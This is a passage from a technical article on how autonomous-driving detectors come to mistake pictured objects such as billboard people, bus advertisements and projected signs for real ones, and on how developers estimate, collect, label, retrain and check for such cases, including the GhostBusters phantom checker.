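These figures don't hold for consecutive video frames, which are not independent. At 20 frames per second, a billboard that stays in view for five seconds fills 100 frames. If such billboards appear in 1 of 100,000 frames, in runs of 100, the car meets a new one on average once in 10 million frames. The 300,000 frames, about four hours of video, then have a 3 percent chance of including one. Reaching a 95 percent chance requires about 417 hours of driving, and collecting 500 different billboards requires nearly eight years of continuous driving.

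The frames in a run aren't identical, since the billboard grows as the car approaches. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations $m$ related ones are worth when they estimate an average:

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same run. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a run of 100 frames gives about as much information as two independent frames. Cars that drive the same route every day also keep filming the same billboards, so a developer should count different billboards rather than frames.

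### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A log of odd situations also contains information about those that haven't turned up yet. Suppose a fleet of test cars has logged $N$ odd scenes, people have sorted them into kinds, and $N_1$ kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on wartime codes, gives the probability that the next odd scene will be of a new kind:

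$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If 1,200 of 10,000 logged scenes are the only ones of their kind, the next scene has about a 12 percent chance of being of a kind not in the log. This is because a scene removed from the log at random has a 12 percent chance of being the only one of its kind, and the next scene to arrive is in much the same position as the one removed.

The 12 percent is the combined probability of all the unseen kinds. There could be a few hundred of them or many thousands, and the estimate doesn't show how dangerous any of them is.

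The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the test cars drove in pairs and both logged everything, every kind would be logged at least twice, so the estimate would be zero. A log from one city in summer also provides little information about another city in winter.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort the scenes. A new advertisement will seldom count as a new kind if all advertisements showing a person are one kind, but often will if each advertising campaign is its own kind. Two estimates are comparable only if they use the same sorting rules.

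The log must also be a fair sample of the odd scenes the cars meet. If a car saves a scene only when the driver overrides the system, the log will omit every billboard whose pictures the detector mistook for real objects without making the car brake. Those billboards will then have no effect on the estimate, however common they are on the road.

### Counting combinations

Once developers have chosen the factors that matter, they can lay them out in a grid. A finer grid than the earlier one of 24 situations might have these values:

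- four media: print, screen, projection and painting
- six classes: person, cyclist, car, traffic light, stop sign and speed-limit sign
- three lighting conditions: day, dusk and night
- four distances: under 5 m, 5 to 15 m, 15 to 40 m, and over 40 m

That makes 4 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 288 cells. If each cell needs 50 examples, full coverage takes at least 14,400, and far more in practice because some cells fill much faster than others.

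Software testers have a similar problem, since they can't try every combination of settings. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* points to evidence that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all software failures. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) therefore applies a measure from software testing, combinatorial coverage, to training and test sets:

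$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{valid combinations of } t \text{ values in the dataset}}{\text{all valid combinations of } t \text{ values}}$$

With $t = 2$, this measures pairs of values, such as "screen" with "night". The grid has 106 of them:

$$4{\times}6 + 4{\times}3 + 4{\times}4 + 6{\times}3 + 6{\times}4 + 3{\times}4 = 106$$

Each image contains six pairs, so a small dataset can include every pair. Here, 24 well-chosen images are enough. Each class appears once in every medium and once at every distance, and the lighting varies from image to image.

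| Values combined | Possible combinations | Present in the 24 images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| Two | 106 | 106 | 100% |
| Three | 288 | 96 | 33% |
| Four (a whole cell) | 288 | 24 | 8% |

Pairwise coverage is complete, yet 264 of the 288 cells are empty. For example, the dataset could have a person on a screen by day, a car on a screen at night and a printed person at night, but no person on a screen at night. This gap does little harm if the detector learns from the car to recognize a glowing rectangle as a screen and applies this to people. If it learns this only for cars, the pairwise figure is misleading.

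Developers should leave impossible combinations out of the count. Sunlight washes out most projections, so they might exclude projections by day, which leaves 264 cells and 105 pairs. They also have to divide continuous factors such as distance into bands, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) points out. Using two distance bands instead of four would halve the number of cells and could double the reported coverage of whole cells with no new images. The paper also notes that researchers have criticised earlier uses of combinatorial coverage in deep learning.

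*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a variant that measures the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. Suppose test cars in a new city film depictions that contain 80 of the pairs, and 12 of those are missing from the training set. The difference is 15 percent, and the 12 missing pairs are the ones to look for. This method avoids counting pairs that never occur on the road, but it requires a sample from the place where the detector will operate.

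### Hazard checklists

A grid includes only the factors its designers thought of. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) tried to identify factors more systematically by adapting the Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), which safety engineers use to search complex systems for things that could go wrong.

The analysis divides a scene into parts such as light sources, objects and the camera. Each part has parameters, such as number, position and texture. Experts combine every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less", "part of" and "reverse", then write down what each combination could mean and how it might mislead an algorithm. According to Zendel and colleagues, nine experts spent a year on this and produced more than 900 entries.

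The entry closest to a poster in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines an object's texture with the guide words "as well as". In this entry, the texture resembles the silhouette of another object, and the algorithm reports that object by mistake. Other entries describe a "virtual object" taken for real and a wall that shows a projected video, and several cover mirror images. None of these entries mentions a poster or a photograph, so a developer has to connect the misleading texture to a picture of a man printed on the side of a bus.

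The checklist has proved useful in another task, stereo matching. Zendel and colleagues marked the hazards in two datasets, and six algorithms did worse at those hazards than on average. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), applied a shorter checklist to five datasets and listed test cases missing from all of them. The main checklist has since grown to more than 1,000 entries, according to *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. These results support the method, but they don't show that it would catch a detector's mistakes on posters.

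### Taxonomies of corner cases

Researchers in automated driving often call edge cases "corner cases", and several have sorted them into taxonomies. One taxonomy, reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), ranges from camera faults such as dead pixels to whole scenarios such as accidents. It gives "people on a billboard" as an example of a contextual or collective anomaly in a single frame. A billboard pedestrian fits the definition of a contextual anomaly well, because it is a familiar thing in an unusual setting.

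*3CSim* (2024) covers depictions in more detail. Its 32 corner cases for the driving simulator CARLA include roadside advertisements that look like something a driver must react to, such as a video advertisement in which a pedestrian holds a soft drink and a party billboard with a picture of a traffic light. Most of these examples could make a car stop unnecessarily. But an advertisement showing a green traffic light could make a car go when it shouldn't, a more serious error that tests of false braking would miss.

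Other definitions make depictions easy to overlook. Huang and colleagues found that "anomaly" often means an unfamiliar class of object in research on still images, and an abnormal movement in research on video. A pedestrian on a poster fits neither definition, because pedestrians are a familiar class and the figure doesn't move. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) had already reported that the field lacked generally accepted definitions.

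*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case relative to the data that developers have collected for training, so the same billboard can be a corner case for one detector and routine for another. This definition is more useful than a fixed list of corner cases for finding what a particular training set lacks, but applying it still takes judgment. For example, a "semantic" corner case shows a new object in an image whose overall appearance matches the training data, and someone has to decide whether a pedestrian on a billboard is a new object or another example of a person.

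### The road-safety standard

Car makers also work from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't cope with the situation, for instance because it misperceives its surroundings. This matches Nassi and colleagues' view that phantoms aren't bugs.

ISO 21448 calls the circumstance that sets off such a failure a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The standard's scope and definitions don't mention pictures of objects, but an advertisement that made a car brake would qualify. A stop sign projected to fool a car may not, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and refers to a separate standard for attacks. A team working from ISO 21448 alone could therefore list ordinary advertisements and leave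 out deliberate projections, even though both may require the same training images.

ISO 21448 calls for developers to evaluate known scenarios and look for unknown ones. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) reports that the standard gives a non-exhaustive list of factors to consider, but no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) still found no mature method. The standard's forerunner (ISO, 2019) suggests using lessons from the field, randomised inputs, long test drives and guesses based on experience, and mentions combinatorial testing as a way to derive test cases.

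According to that earlier document, a trigger can be very rare across a fleet and still be unacceptable if a car reacts badly to it every time, such as a particular structure that always causes excessive braking. A mural beside one junction would barely change a fleet's average rate of false braking, but someone who commutes past it could experience the fault twice a day.

### Finding weak groups without a list

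Slice discovery starts from a model's errors instead of a list of rare cases. It looks for groups of similar examples, called slices, on which the model does badly. Many earlier methods need a description of each image, such as "rainy" or "dark". Others compare whole images, which suits classifiers but not detectors, because one street image can contain several correct detections and a false detection of an object pictured on a poster.

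Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, designed a method for detectors. It works in four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled validation images and sort the results into true positives, false positives and false negatives.
2. Crop the image around each result, once closely and once with a region twice the size. A pretrained network turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
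3. Join the two embeddings, compress them to ten numbers, and search the false positives and false negatives for dense clusters. Each cluster is a slice, and isolated errors count as noise.
4. Add the true positives that lie close to each slice, then calculate its precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found).

Language models then suggest what the errors in a slice have in common. In one example, a car detector drew a box around three barrels. A wider crop of the image showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explained the mistake.

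The wider crop should also help with billboards, since it may include the billboard's frame or the wall behind it. A group made up of 40 false detections on billboards and ten correct detections of real people nearby would have a precision of 20 percent. A developer would notice the low precision even if nobody had thought of billboards beforehand.

However, the method can find a slice only if the validation images contain it. If a case occurs in 1 of 100,000 images, a validation set of 12,000 independent images has an 89 percent chance of containing no example. Even if it contains one, the clustering step will probably discard the error as noise. Developers often take training and validation images from the same drives, so a case missing from one set is likely to be missing from the other.

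Labels can also hide a slice. If annotators boxed posters as people or marked them as ignored, a detection on a poster usually doesn't count as an error. So if no billboard slice appears, the detector may be rejecting billboards, the images may contain too few of them, or the labels may be hiding the errors.

A search can help separate these explanations. Yan and colleagues' system lets users define a slice in words, so a developer could search for "a person on a billboard" and inspect the matches. If there are none, and the search model recognises billboards, the problem is probably a gap in the data. But the developer still needs a list, because someone has to think of billboards before searching for them.

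### What long-tail driving datasets contain

Datasets of rare driving scenes seem an obvious place to look for depictions. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes one that Waymo built from its driving logs for systems that plan a path directly from camera images. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, 2,037 of them for training.

To find the scenes, the researchers combined hand-written rules with a language model that can interpret images. The rules used automatic labels for objects, road layout and predicted movement. In a test on 6,391,012 miles of driving, this method selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept 30 percent of that selection, or about 0.03 percent of the total.

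The dataset has 11 categories, including construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, debris and emergency vehicles. The published selection criteria include animals, flooded roads, open car doors and pedestrians who behave unexpectedly, but no posters, screens or other pictures. Some segments probably contain pictures anyway, since a car in a city passes many advertisements. Selection for one category also involved a search with Gemini, Google's AI model, for "certain long-tail objects", which are not specified in the criteria.

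The selection method makes it unlikely that many scenes were chosen because they contained depictions. For each segment, labellers had to find a critical moment that called for an important driving decision, such as slowing down or giving way. The correct response to a pedestrian on a billboard is to carry on as before, so a scene in which the car did this has no such moment. The automatic labels would not have identified depictions either. If Waymo's perception system had rejected the billboard pedestrian, the log would have contained nothing for the rules to match, and if it had accepted the figure, the log would have contained an ordinary pedestrian.

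Xu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes from 0 to 100, based on their complexity, risk and unusual features. The top tenth of their scenes averaged about 93, higher than in the other datasets they compared. Bus advertisements would probably add little to this rating because they are common. For a detector, the relevant rarity is how seldom the training data shows that people pictured in bus advertisements should not be detected as people.

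The scoring could still expose some false braking. Raters scored each of three possible paths out of 10, usually taking off two points for a safety problem and one for unnecessary braking. A system scores well if its path stays close to a highly rated one. A system that braked for a billboard at the rated moment could lose points, but the score wouldn't show why it had braked.

Combining datasets doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *UniUGP* (2025) pools Waymo's dataset with five others, including collections of road accidents and small obstacles. It tests a model's understanding with questions about small objects, the parties involved in accidents, and whether an accident is about to happen. None of those topics requires a model to tell a real object from a picture of one.

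One person could count the depictions directly by checking all 4,021 Waymo segments for billboards, screens and murals, which would take about 67 hours at one minute per segment.

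## How missing examples are collected, made and labelled

A developer who knows a training set lacks a kind of picture can collect examples, label them and retrain the detector. Large self-driving companies repeat this cycle continually. Suppose a city bus has an advertisement on its side with a life-size photograph of a woman, and the detector reports her as a pedestrian. The developer wants to stop this without making the detector miss real people at bus stops.

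### Noticing the mistake

Woven by Toyota's *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a tool that stores a detector's results for every test image. Engineers can sort hundreds of thousands of images in less than a minute, and they used the tool to look for pedestrians the detector had missed. The tool could also list confident pedestrian boxes that match no label. The woman pictured on the bus would appear near the top of that list, unless annotators had labelled her as a person.

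Most images from the road have no labels, so developers look for odd behaviour instead. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that search driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes. Like the selection for Waymo's long-tail dataset, these models would probably pass over a scene in which the car boxed the woman and drove on correctly. *nuReasoning* (2026) makes this limit an explicit rule by prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to value a clip only if something unusual clearly changed how the car drove, and not for a rare object alone.

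A detected pedestrian who travels at 40 km/h and stays in the same place within the outline of a bus is almost certainly a picture or a passenger. A simple rule could save such frames even when the car doesn't react to them, but it would miss an advertisement on a parked bus.

### Triggers in a fleet of cars

Tesla uses its customers' cars to find more examples, a method that its accounts of its "data engine" made well known. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) describes cars sending back images of likely stop signs, which gave Tesla a sample of about 10,000. By 2021 the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers for finding examples, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Tesla also ran new models in "ghost mode", observed their predictions, turned the wrong ones into tests, added similar examples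 to the training set and retrained.

Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent filed in 2019, explains how a trigger can work:

1. Engineers gather a small set of examples, perhaps 100 to 1,000, with and without the target.
2. They run these through a copy of the cars' network and save the output of an intermediate layer, a list of numbers $h$.
3. They train a small classifier on those lists and send it to the cars wirelessly.
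4. Each car scores the images it is already processing and uploads those above a threshold, subject to limits such as one upload every 30 minutes.
5. People, or a more accurate model, check the uploads and discard the wrong ones. Annotators label the rest.

In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights the same length as $h$ (for example, 1,024 numbers), and $b$ is a constant. The car already computes $h$ for driving, so a trigger adds little computation.

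Even a mediocre trigger saves a lot of reviewing. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a person in a bus advertisement, and the trigger catches 80 percent of those images while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Reviewers will then find one advertisement image in every 13 or 14 uploads, instead of one in 1,000. Collecting 500 of them will take about 6,700 uploads.

The trigger can use only what the network's features contain. If the network has learned nothing about flat surfaces, the trigger may respond to any person close to a bus and return many images of people boarding one. Karpathy notes that intermediate layers hold more information than the final output, which may help.

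The first examples also affect which images are collected. A trigger trained on shampoo advertisements photographed from the side may miss a film poster seen at an angle. Karpathy's remedy is to have every car near a known location send images, whatever their scores. This works better for billboards and murals than for pictures on buses, because buses move.

Triggers remain in use at Tesla. They capture rare cases from a fleet that generates 500 years of driving data a day, according to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools*, an account of a Tesla talk from October 2025.

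### Searching recorded drives

A search tool lets developers look through drives they have already recorded. VentureBeat's *Waymo's AI content search tool lets engineers find objects* describes one that uses technology similar to the search in Google Photos. In a typical text search, one network turns each image into a list of numbers $u$ and another turns the query into a list $v$ of the same length. The program ranks images by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

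$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The developer can compute the image lists once and then try descriptions such as "a woman in an advertisement on a bus" or "a bus covered in a film poster".

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such searches find rare things in 423,798 driving images from 11 datasets. Annotators spent over 7,000 hours checking every image for 90 rare classes, at more than a minute each, which shows why developers want an effective search. Searching with text worked better than searching with example images, and further training on the task helped considerably, but the researchers still call the results unsatisfactory.

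One of their measures is R-precision. If 40 images in a log show the bus advertisement, R-precision is the share of the top 40 search results that show it. With a score of 25 percent, the developer finds ten of the images in the top 40 and has to look further down for the other 30.

The *SearchAD* classes separate real cows, deer and horses from statues of them, but no class covers pictures of people. The woman may also be hard to find because one list of numbers has to describe the whole street, and she may fill only a tiny part of it. The developer could instead find advertisements first and then look for person boxes inside them. *ADNet* (2018) describes a network that recognises images containing billboards. It sometimes misclassified the back of a truck or a road sign as a billboard, but a reviewer can discard those images quickly.

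Companies also let a program choose which images to label, a method called active learning. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system at the chip maker NVIDIA. Many active-learning methods favour images the model is unsure about. A method that relied only on uncertainty would skip the woman on the bus if the detector gave her a score of 0.98.

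### Mining the detector's own mistakes

In hard-negative mining, the developer instead runs the current detector on labelled images and keeps the background regions that it confidently misclassifies as people. This suits the bus advertisement well because it selects exactly the pictures that the detector still gets wrong.

*Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* (2018) describes adding frames to a pedestrian detector's training data if they contained a false detection with a confidence above 0.3. The new detector found more pedestrians at the same number of false positives, but its average precision didn't change, and the method did not eliminate the strongest false positives. The paper suggests that too many such frames can teach a network to filter out mistakes at the expense of detecting pedestrians.

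### Staging, pasting and simulating pictures

When the logs hold too few examples, developers can make some. Nassi and colleagues suggest mounting a projector on the roof of the car that carries the camera. The projected figure stays at the same place in the image as the car moves and the surface behind it changes, so it is easy to label. This method works mainly at night. For the bus advertisement, the team could fix large prints to a van and film it in traffic at different times of day. They should change the prints often, because repeated frames of one picture add little to the training data.

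Pasting photographs into existing images gives more variety. For example, a program can take an image of a plain bus, mark the four corners of a panel on its side, and warp a photograph to fit them, which gives the photograph the panel's perspective. The program can then label the result correctly without an annotator. It should also match the photograph's blur, noise and lighting to the rest of the image.

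A conventional simulator can build the same scene from a flat panel with a photograph on it and give the exact depth of every point. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) tested rendered images on a related problem, detecting pedestrians in unusual situations. A game engine produced the images, and a second network selected those that looked realistic. A detector trained on both these images and real photographs did better than the same network trained only on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark. But the added images showed people the detector was supposed to find, so the result doesn't establish that rendered posters would teach it to reject pictures.

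Newer simulators generate the scene with a neural network. Waymo (2026) describes one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. Engineers can ask in words for an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and the model produces camera images and lidar data. It can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. NVIDIA similarly argues for its generative simulator, OmniDreams, on the grounds that simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes are limited by what the cameras captured.

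Waymo's published examples include no advertisements. Pictures of people pose a particular problem for its generative model, which Waymo trained to produce lidar data using knowledge learned from flat video. Networks that estimate depth from single images often predict depth in flat posters. If Waymo's model makes the same mistake with a picture of a woman on the side of a bus, she will stand out from the bus in the simulated lidar data, and a system trained on that data will learn that pictures have depth. A developer can check for this by fitting a plane to the generated lidar points on the picture and looking for a person-shaped bulge.

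### Three ways to label the advertisement

The main choices for labelling a pictured object are *background*, *a class of its own* and *an attribute on the object*. In the table, $q$ is the detector's probability that the region shows a person, $d$ is its probability for a separate "depicted person" class, and $r$ is its probability that a detected person is real.

| Label for the woman on the bus | Classification loss | Box loss |
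|---|---|---|
| Background | $-\log(1-q)$ | None |
| Depicted person | $-\log d$ | Yes |
| Person, with the attribute "not real" | $-\log q - \log(1-r)$ | Yes |

The background label only lowers $q$. If the detector gives the woman a $q$ of 0.9, the loss is 2.3, and it falls to 0.1 once $q$ reaches 0.1. This label is the simplest choice for a car, but it does not reward the detector for recognising that the region shows a picture of a person rather than of a tree.

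With a separate class, the probabilities for person, depicted person ($d$) and background usually add up to 1, so raising $d$ lowers the other two. The detector also has to find the picture and fit a box to it. In a design like Faster R-CNN, the first stage learns to pass the picture on as an object, and the second stage classifies it. Braun and colleagues proposed this approach for EuroCity Persons.

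The attribute's loss instead pushes $q$ up. The detector learns that the picture shows a person, and a separate output, $r$, learns that she isn't real. An art search can use $q$ alone, while a car can use $q \times r$. The same $r$ output can serve every class, so pictures on buses that show cars or dogs would also help train it, which is useful when examples are rare. But if a developer forgets to use $r$, the detector will accept more pictures than before.

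No published study appears to compare these three choices on depictions. The attribute keeps the most information, and a developer can convert it into either of the other labels later.

Automatic labelling could undermine any of them. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a progression from manual to fully automatic labelling. An automatic labeller that uses only camera images may make the same mistake as the detector and label the woman as a pedestrian. One that also uses lidar is more likely to avoid this mistake, because lidar can show that the panel is flat.

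### How often to show a rare example

Suppose the developer has 500 advertisements in a training set of a million images. With 16 images in each training batch, an advertisement turns up about once in 125 batches. If the program repeats each one 20 times per pass through the data, one turns up about every six batches. Over 12 passes, the detector trains on each advertisement 240 times, which makes them easier to memorise.

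Developers can instead multiply the loss on each advertisement by a weight $a$. A weight of 20 has about the same average effect on the gradient as showing the example 20 times, but it acts in rare large steps instead of frequent small ones. Very large steps can make training unstable, so developers may combine a modest weight with some repetition.

Both methods have a cost when the image lacks the cues that separate pictures from people. Imagine figures so distant that the detector can't tell them apart, of which $n_r$ are real and $n_p$ are pictures labelled as background. The detector has to give them all the same probability $q$, and the loss is

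$$L(q) = -n_r \log q - a\, n_p \log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

$$q = \frac{n_r}{n_r + a\, n_p}$$

In the earlier poster example, with 1,000 real people and ten pictures, a weight of 20 lowers $q$ from 0.99 to 0.83, and a weight of 100 lowers it to 0.5. If the car acts only on detections above 0.9, a weight of 20 would make it ignore all 1,000 people.

It is therefore safer to give extra weight only to advertisements that are large and sharp enough to show a frame, a surface or a mismatch in lighting. The developer can mark distant ones as ignored. The developer has to find a suitable weight by experiment, raising it in steps and measuring both the share of advertisements that the detector accepts and the share of real people that it misses.

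### When a real person becomes background

A wrong negative is a real object that training treats as background. Adding many pictures of people as background makes this mistake more likely. Braun and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by deleting boxes from EuroCity Persons. When they deleted a quarter of the boxes, the miss rate rose by 2.3 points, and real people sampled as background accounted for about 1.7 of those points. Deleting 10 percent of the boxes raised the miss rate by 0.8 points.

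Selecting hard examples made the damage worse. With a quarter of the boxes deleted, the miss rate of another detector, R-FCN, rose by 1.7 points without such selection and by 3.0 points with it. This is because the selection method picks the regions with the largest losses, and a person whose box is missing can have a large loss as background. If the detector gives that region a probability of 0.95 of being a person, its background loss is 3.0, compared with 0.01 for a patch of road with a probability of 0.01.

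An annotator may mistake a passenger standing in front of a bus-stop advertisement for part of the picture. If the labelling program treats the whole panel as background, the detector learns to reject a real person. If this happens to one passenger in 2 percent of the 500 advertisements, ten people are wrongly labelled as background. If each of these examples has a weight of 20, together they affect training as much as 200 wrong negatives with the ordinary weight of 1.

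Real passengers also sit behind the windows, and some advertisements continue across the glass on perforated film. In EuroCity Persons, annotators boxed and tagged people behind glass, and the scoring ignores them. A similar rule would work here. Annotators should box every real person in front of the panel before marking any of the panel as background. They should mark the windows, and any figure they can't identify, as ignored.

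Some methods of guarding against wrong negatives can also remove the advertisements that were added as negatives on purpose. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual overlap rule can label a box as background even when it contains a pedestrian's torso. It uses a small classifier to score every background candidate during training and remove those that look like pedestrians. This filter would probably also remove the woman pictured on the bus, because she looks like a pedestrian, and the detector would then learn nothing from her. A developer who uses such a filter needs to exempt regions that a person has confirmed as pictures.

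### Retraining and keeping a test

Before retraining, the developer sets some advertisements aside as a permanent test. They should be split by advertising campaign rather than by image, because the same photograph may appear on 200 buses. If the test has 300 different advertisements and the retrained detector accepts none, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it accepts fewer than 1 percent of similar ones. The test should also include images of real people beside buses.

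Every later version of the detector has to pass the same test, so that a change made for another purpose doesn't bring the mistake back. The test gradually loses value if developers keep adjusting the detector to pass it, so they need to add new campaigns from time to time.

Staged and synthetic images need a stricter test because they may contain artefacts, which are traces of how they were made. Pasting, for example, can leave a sharp edge or noise that doesn't match the surroundings. If every pasted figure in the training set is labelled as a picture, the detector can learn to reject pictures by finding those traces. It will then still accept a printed advertisement on a real bus, which has no such traces. One remedy is to use the same software to paste cut-outs of real people into street scenes and label them as people. The traces then appear under both labels, so the detector can't use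 them to tell pictures from people.

Locations can have the same effect. A model trained on Nassi and colleagues' footage could learn to recognise the nine surfaces that carried the projected signs instead of the projections. Filming some real signs in front of the same surfaces would remove that shortcut. The researchers used 80 percent of their data for training and the rest for testing, and they don't report keeping any surface out of training. To test for the shortcut, they could train on eight surfaces, test on the ninth, and repeat for each surface. Researchers who study faked faces do a similar check by training on one dataset and testing on another.

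A change of conditions can make a detector much worse at finding even real people. Braun and colleagues tested detectors trained on comparable sets of images and found that one trained on daytime images had a miss rate of 33.4 percent at night, compared with 18.6 percent for one trained on night-time images. A detector that rejects printed bus advertisements by day may likewise fail to reject illuminated panels after dark.

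Testing the detector on a medium left out of training shows how general the learned rule is. The developer might train on pasted and printed advertisements, then test on real printed ones, screens and murals. Suppose the detector accepts 2 percent of the real prints, 5 percent of the murals and 70 percent of the screens. The low rate on real prints suggests that it didn't rely on traces of pasting, and the low rate on murals suggests that it also learned something about painted surfaces. It has not learned to recognise screens, so the next fleet trigger should target them.

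## Separate models that check whether a detection is real

Retraining a detector to reject pictures can make it miss more real objects. A developer can instead leave the detector unchanged and add a checker, a second model that judges whether a detected object is real. GhostBusters is a checker trained on examples of projected road signs. Other checkers use language models or records of ordinary driving to judge whether a scene makes sense, and need no examples of depictions.

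### Why a checker can be easier to train

Appearance alone is nearly enough to get the labels right in a detector's training set, but a checker's training set contains only things that already look like the object. If half the images show real signs and half show projected ones, accepting anything that looks like a sign is right only half the time. To do better, the network has to use other cues, such as surface or depth. This also explains why a few thousand images can be enough to train a checker.

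A checker has its own threshold, which the developer can change without affecting the detector. It can run only on urgent detections, such as a person in the car's path, and it can use inputs the detector lacks, such as movement between frames. But it can't recover objects the detector missed, and it can reject real ones.

Suppose the detector finds a share $D$ of real objects and accepts a share $A$ of depictions. The checker then flags a share $t$ of those depictions, its true positive rate, and a share $f$ of those real objects, its false positive rate. If the car discards everything flagged, the results are

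$$\text{real objects found} = D(1-f) \qquad \text{depictions accepted} = A(1-t)$$

Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of real objects ($D = 0.90$) and accepts 80 percent of depictions as real ($A = 0.80$). A second model then checks those detections, rejecting 95 percent of the depictions ($t = 0.95$) and 1 percent of the real objects ($f = 0.01$). The share of depictions accepted falls from 80 to 4 percent, while the miss rate for real objects rises from 10 to 10.9 percent.

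That may still be a bad trade, because real pedestrians are far more common than pictured ones. For example, without the checker, a car might brake for 100 real pedestrians for every pictured one, and failing to brake for a real person might be 100 times as bad as braking for nothing. A checker that catches every picture would then do more good than harm only if it flagged fewer than one in 10,000 real pedestrians. The limit is less strict if the car slows down for flagged objects instead of ignoring them.

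### How GhostBusters works

Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters to work from camera images alone. They compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects by eye and listed seven aspects that could give a phantom away: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a US patent application for the same design, gives the steps:

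1. A detector finds a road sign in a video frame of, for example, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.
2. The context network receives the area around the sign, about a ninth of the frame, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. A blank square covers the sign itself, so the network can judge only whether a sign belongs there.
3. The surface network receives a tight crop of the sign in full colour, in which bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
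4. The light network receives a tight crop with one number per pixel, the highest of its red, green and blue values.
5. The depth network receives a map of optical flow, which records how each part of the area around the sign moved between two consecutive frames. Colours encode the direction and speed.
6. A combiner network takes the output of an inner layer from each of the four networks and decides whether the sign is real.

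In the application's example, that inner layer has four values, so the combiner uses 16 numbers, which carry more detail than four yes-or-no outputs would.

The researchers kept the networks separate because they expected a single network to rely mainly on brightness, the most obvious trait of a projected sign. It might then fail on a projection of normal brightness. Simplicity bias raises the same concern. Giving each network a different input forces it to learn from a different cue. On 90 percent of the test images, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others.

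The context network learned where signs usually stand without training on any depictions. Its training data was 20,658 crops of ordinary streets with the centres blanked out, only some of which had contained a sign.

For the other networks, the team drove through a city at night and filmed real signs. They added their footage of 40 kinds of sign projected onto nine surfaces. The combined footage gave 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing.

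### What the results show

Nassi and colleagues report that GhostBusters flagged 99.4 percent of the projected signs in the test, with the threshold set so that it flagged none of the real ones. A single network trained on the same images flagged 97.6 percent according to their later article, but 90.6 percent according to the patent application. Even the lower figure shows that an ordinary network can learn to recognise projections like those in its training set without anyone choosing the cues.

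The patent application also gives results for smaller combinations of the four networks, again with no false positives on the test images:

| Networks used | Projected signs flagged |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context and depth | 72.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
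| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

Oddly, adding the light network to the surface network cuts the result from 79.6 percent to zero, and adding it to the context and surface networks cuts it from 98.6 to 66.7 percent. This may be because the measure allows no false positives. The threshold has to be above the score of the most suspicious real sign, so one unusual sign, perhaps lit by headlights, can push it above the scores of many phantoms.

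Small differences near the bottom of the table therefore mean little. The context network contributes 0.1 percentage points to the full committee, which is two or three images if half the test images showed phantoms.

An average score can hide this weakness. In an earlier version, from January 2020, Nassi and colleagues used only context, surface and light and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99, meaning that the checker scored a randomly chosen phantom as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real sign 99 percent of the time. In the later table, the same three aspects caught only two-thirds of phantoms at the strict threshold, the kind of setting needed in a car.

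The zero false positives also need care, because the researchers chose the threshold using the test images. Some new real signs would score above it. If the test contained $n$ independent images of real signs, the expected share of new ones above the highest of those scores is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

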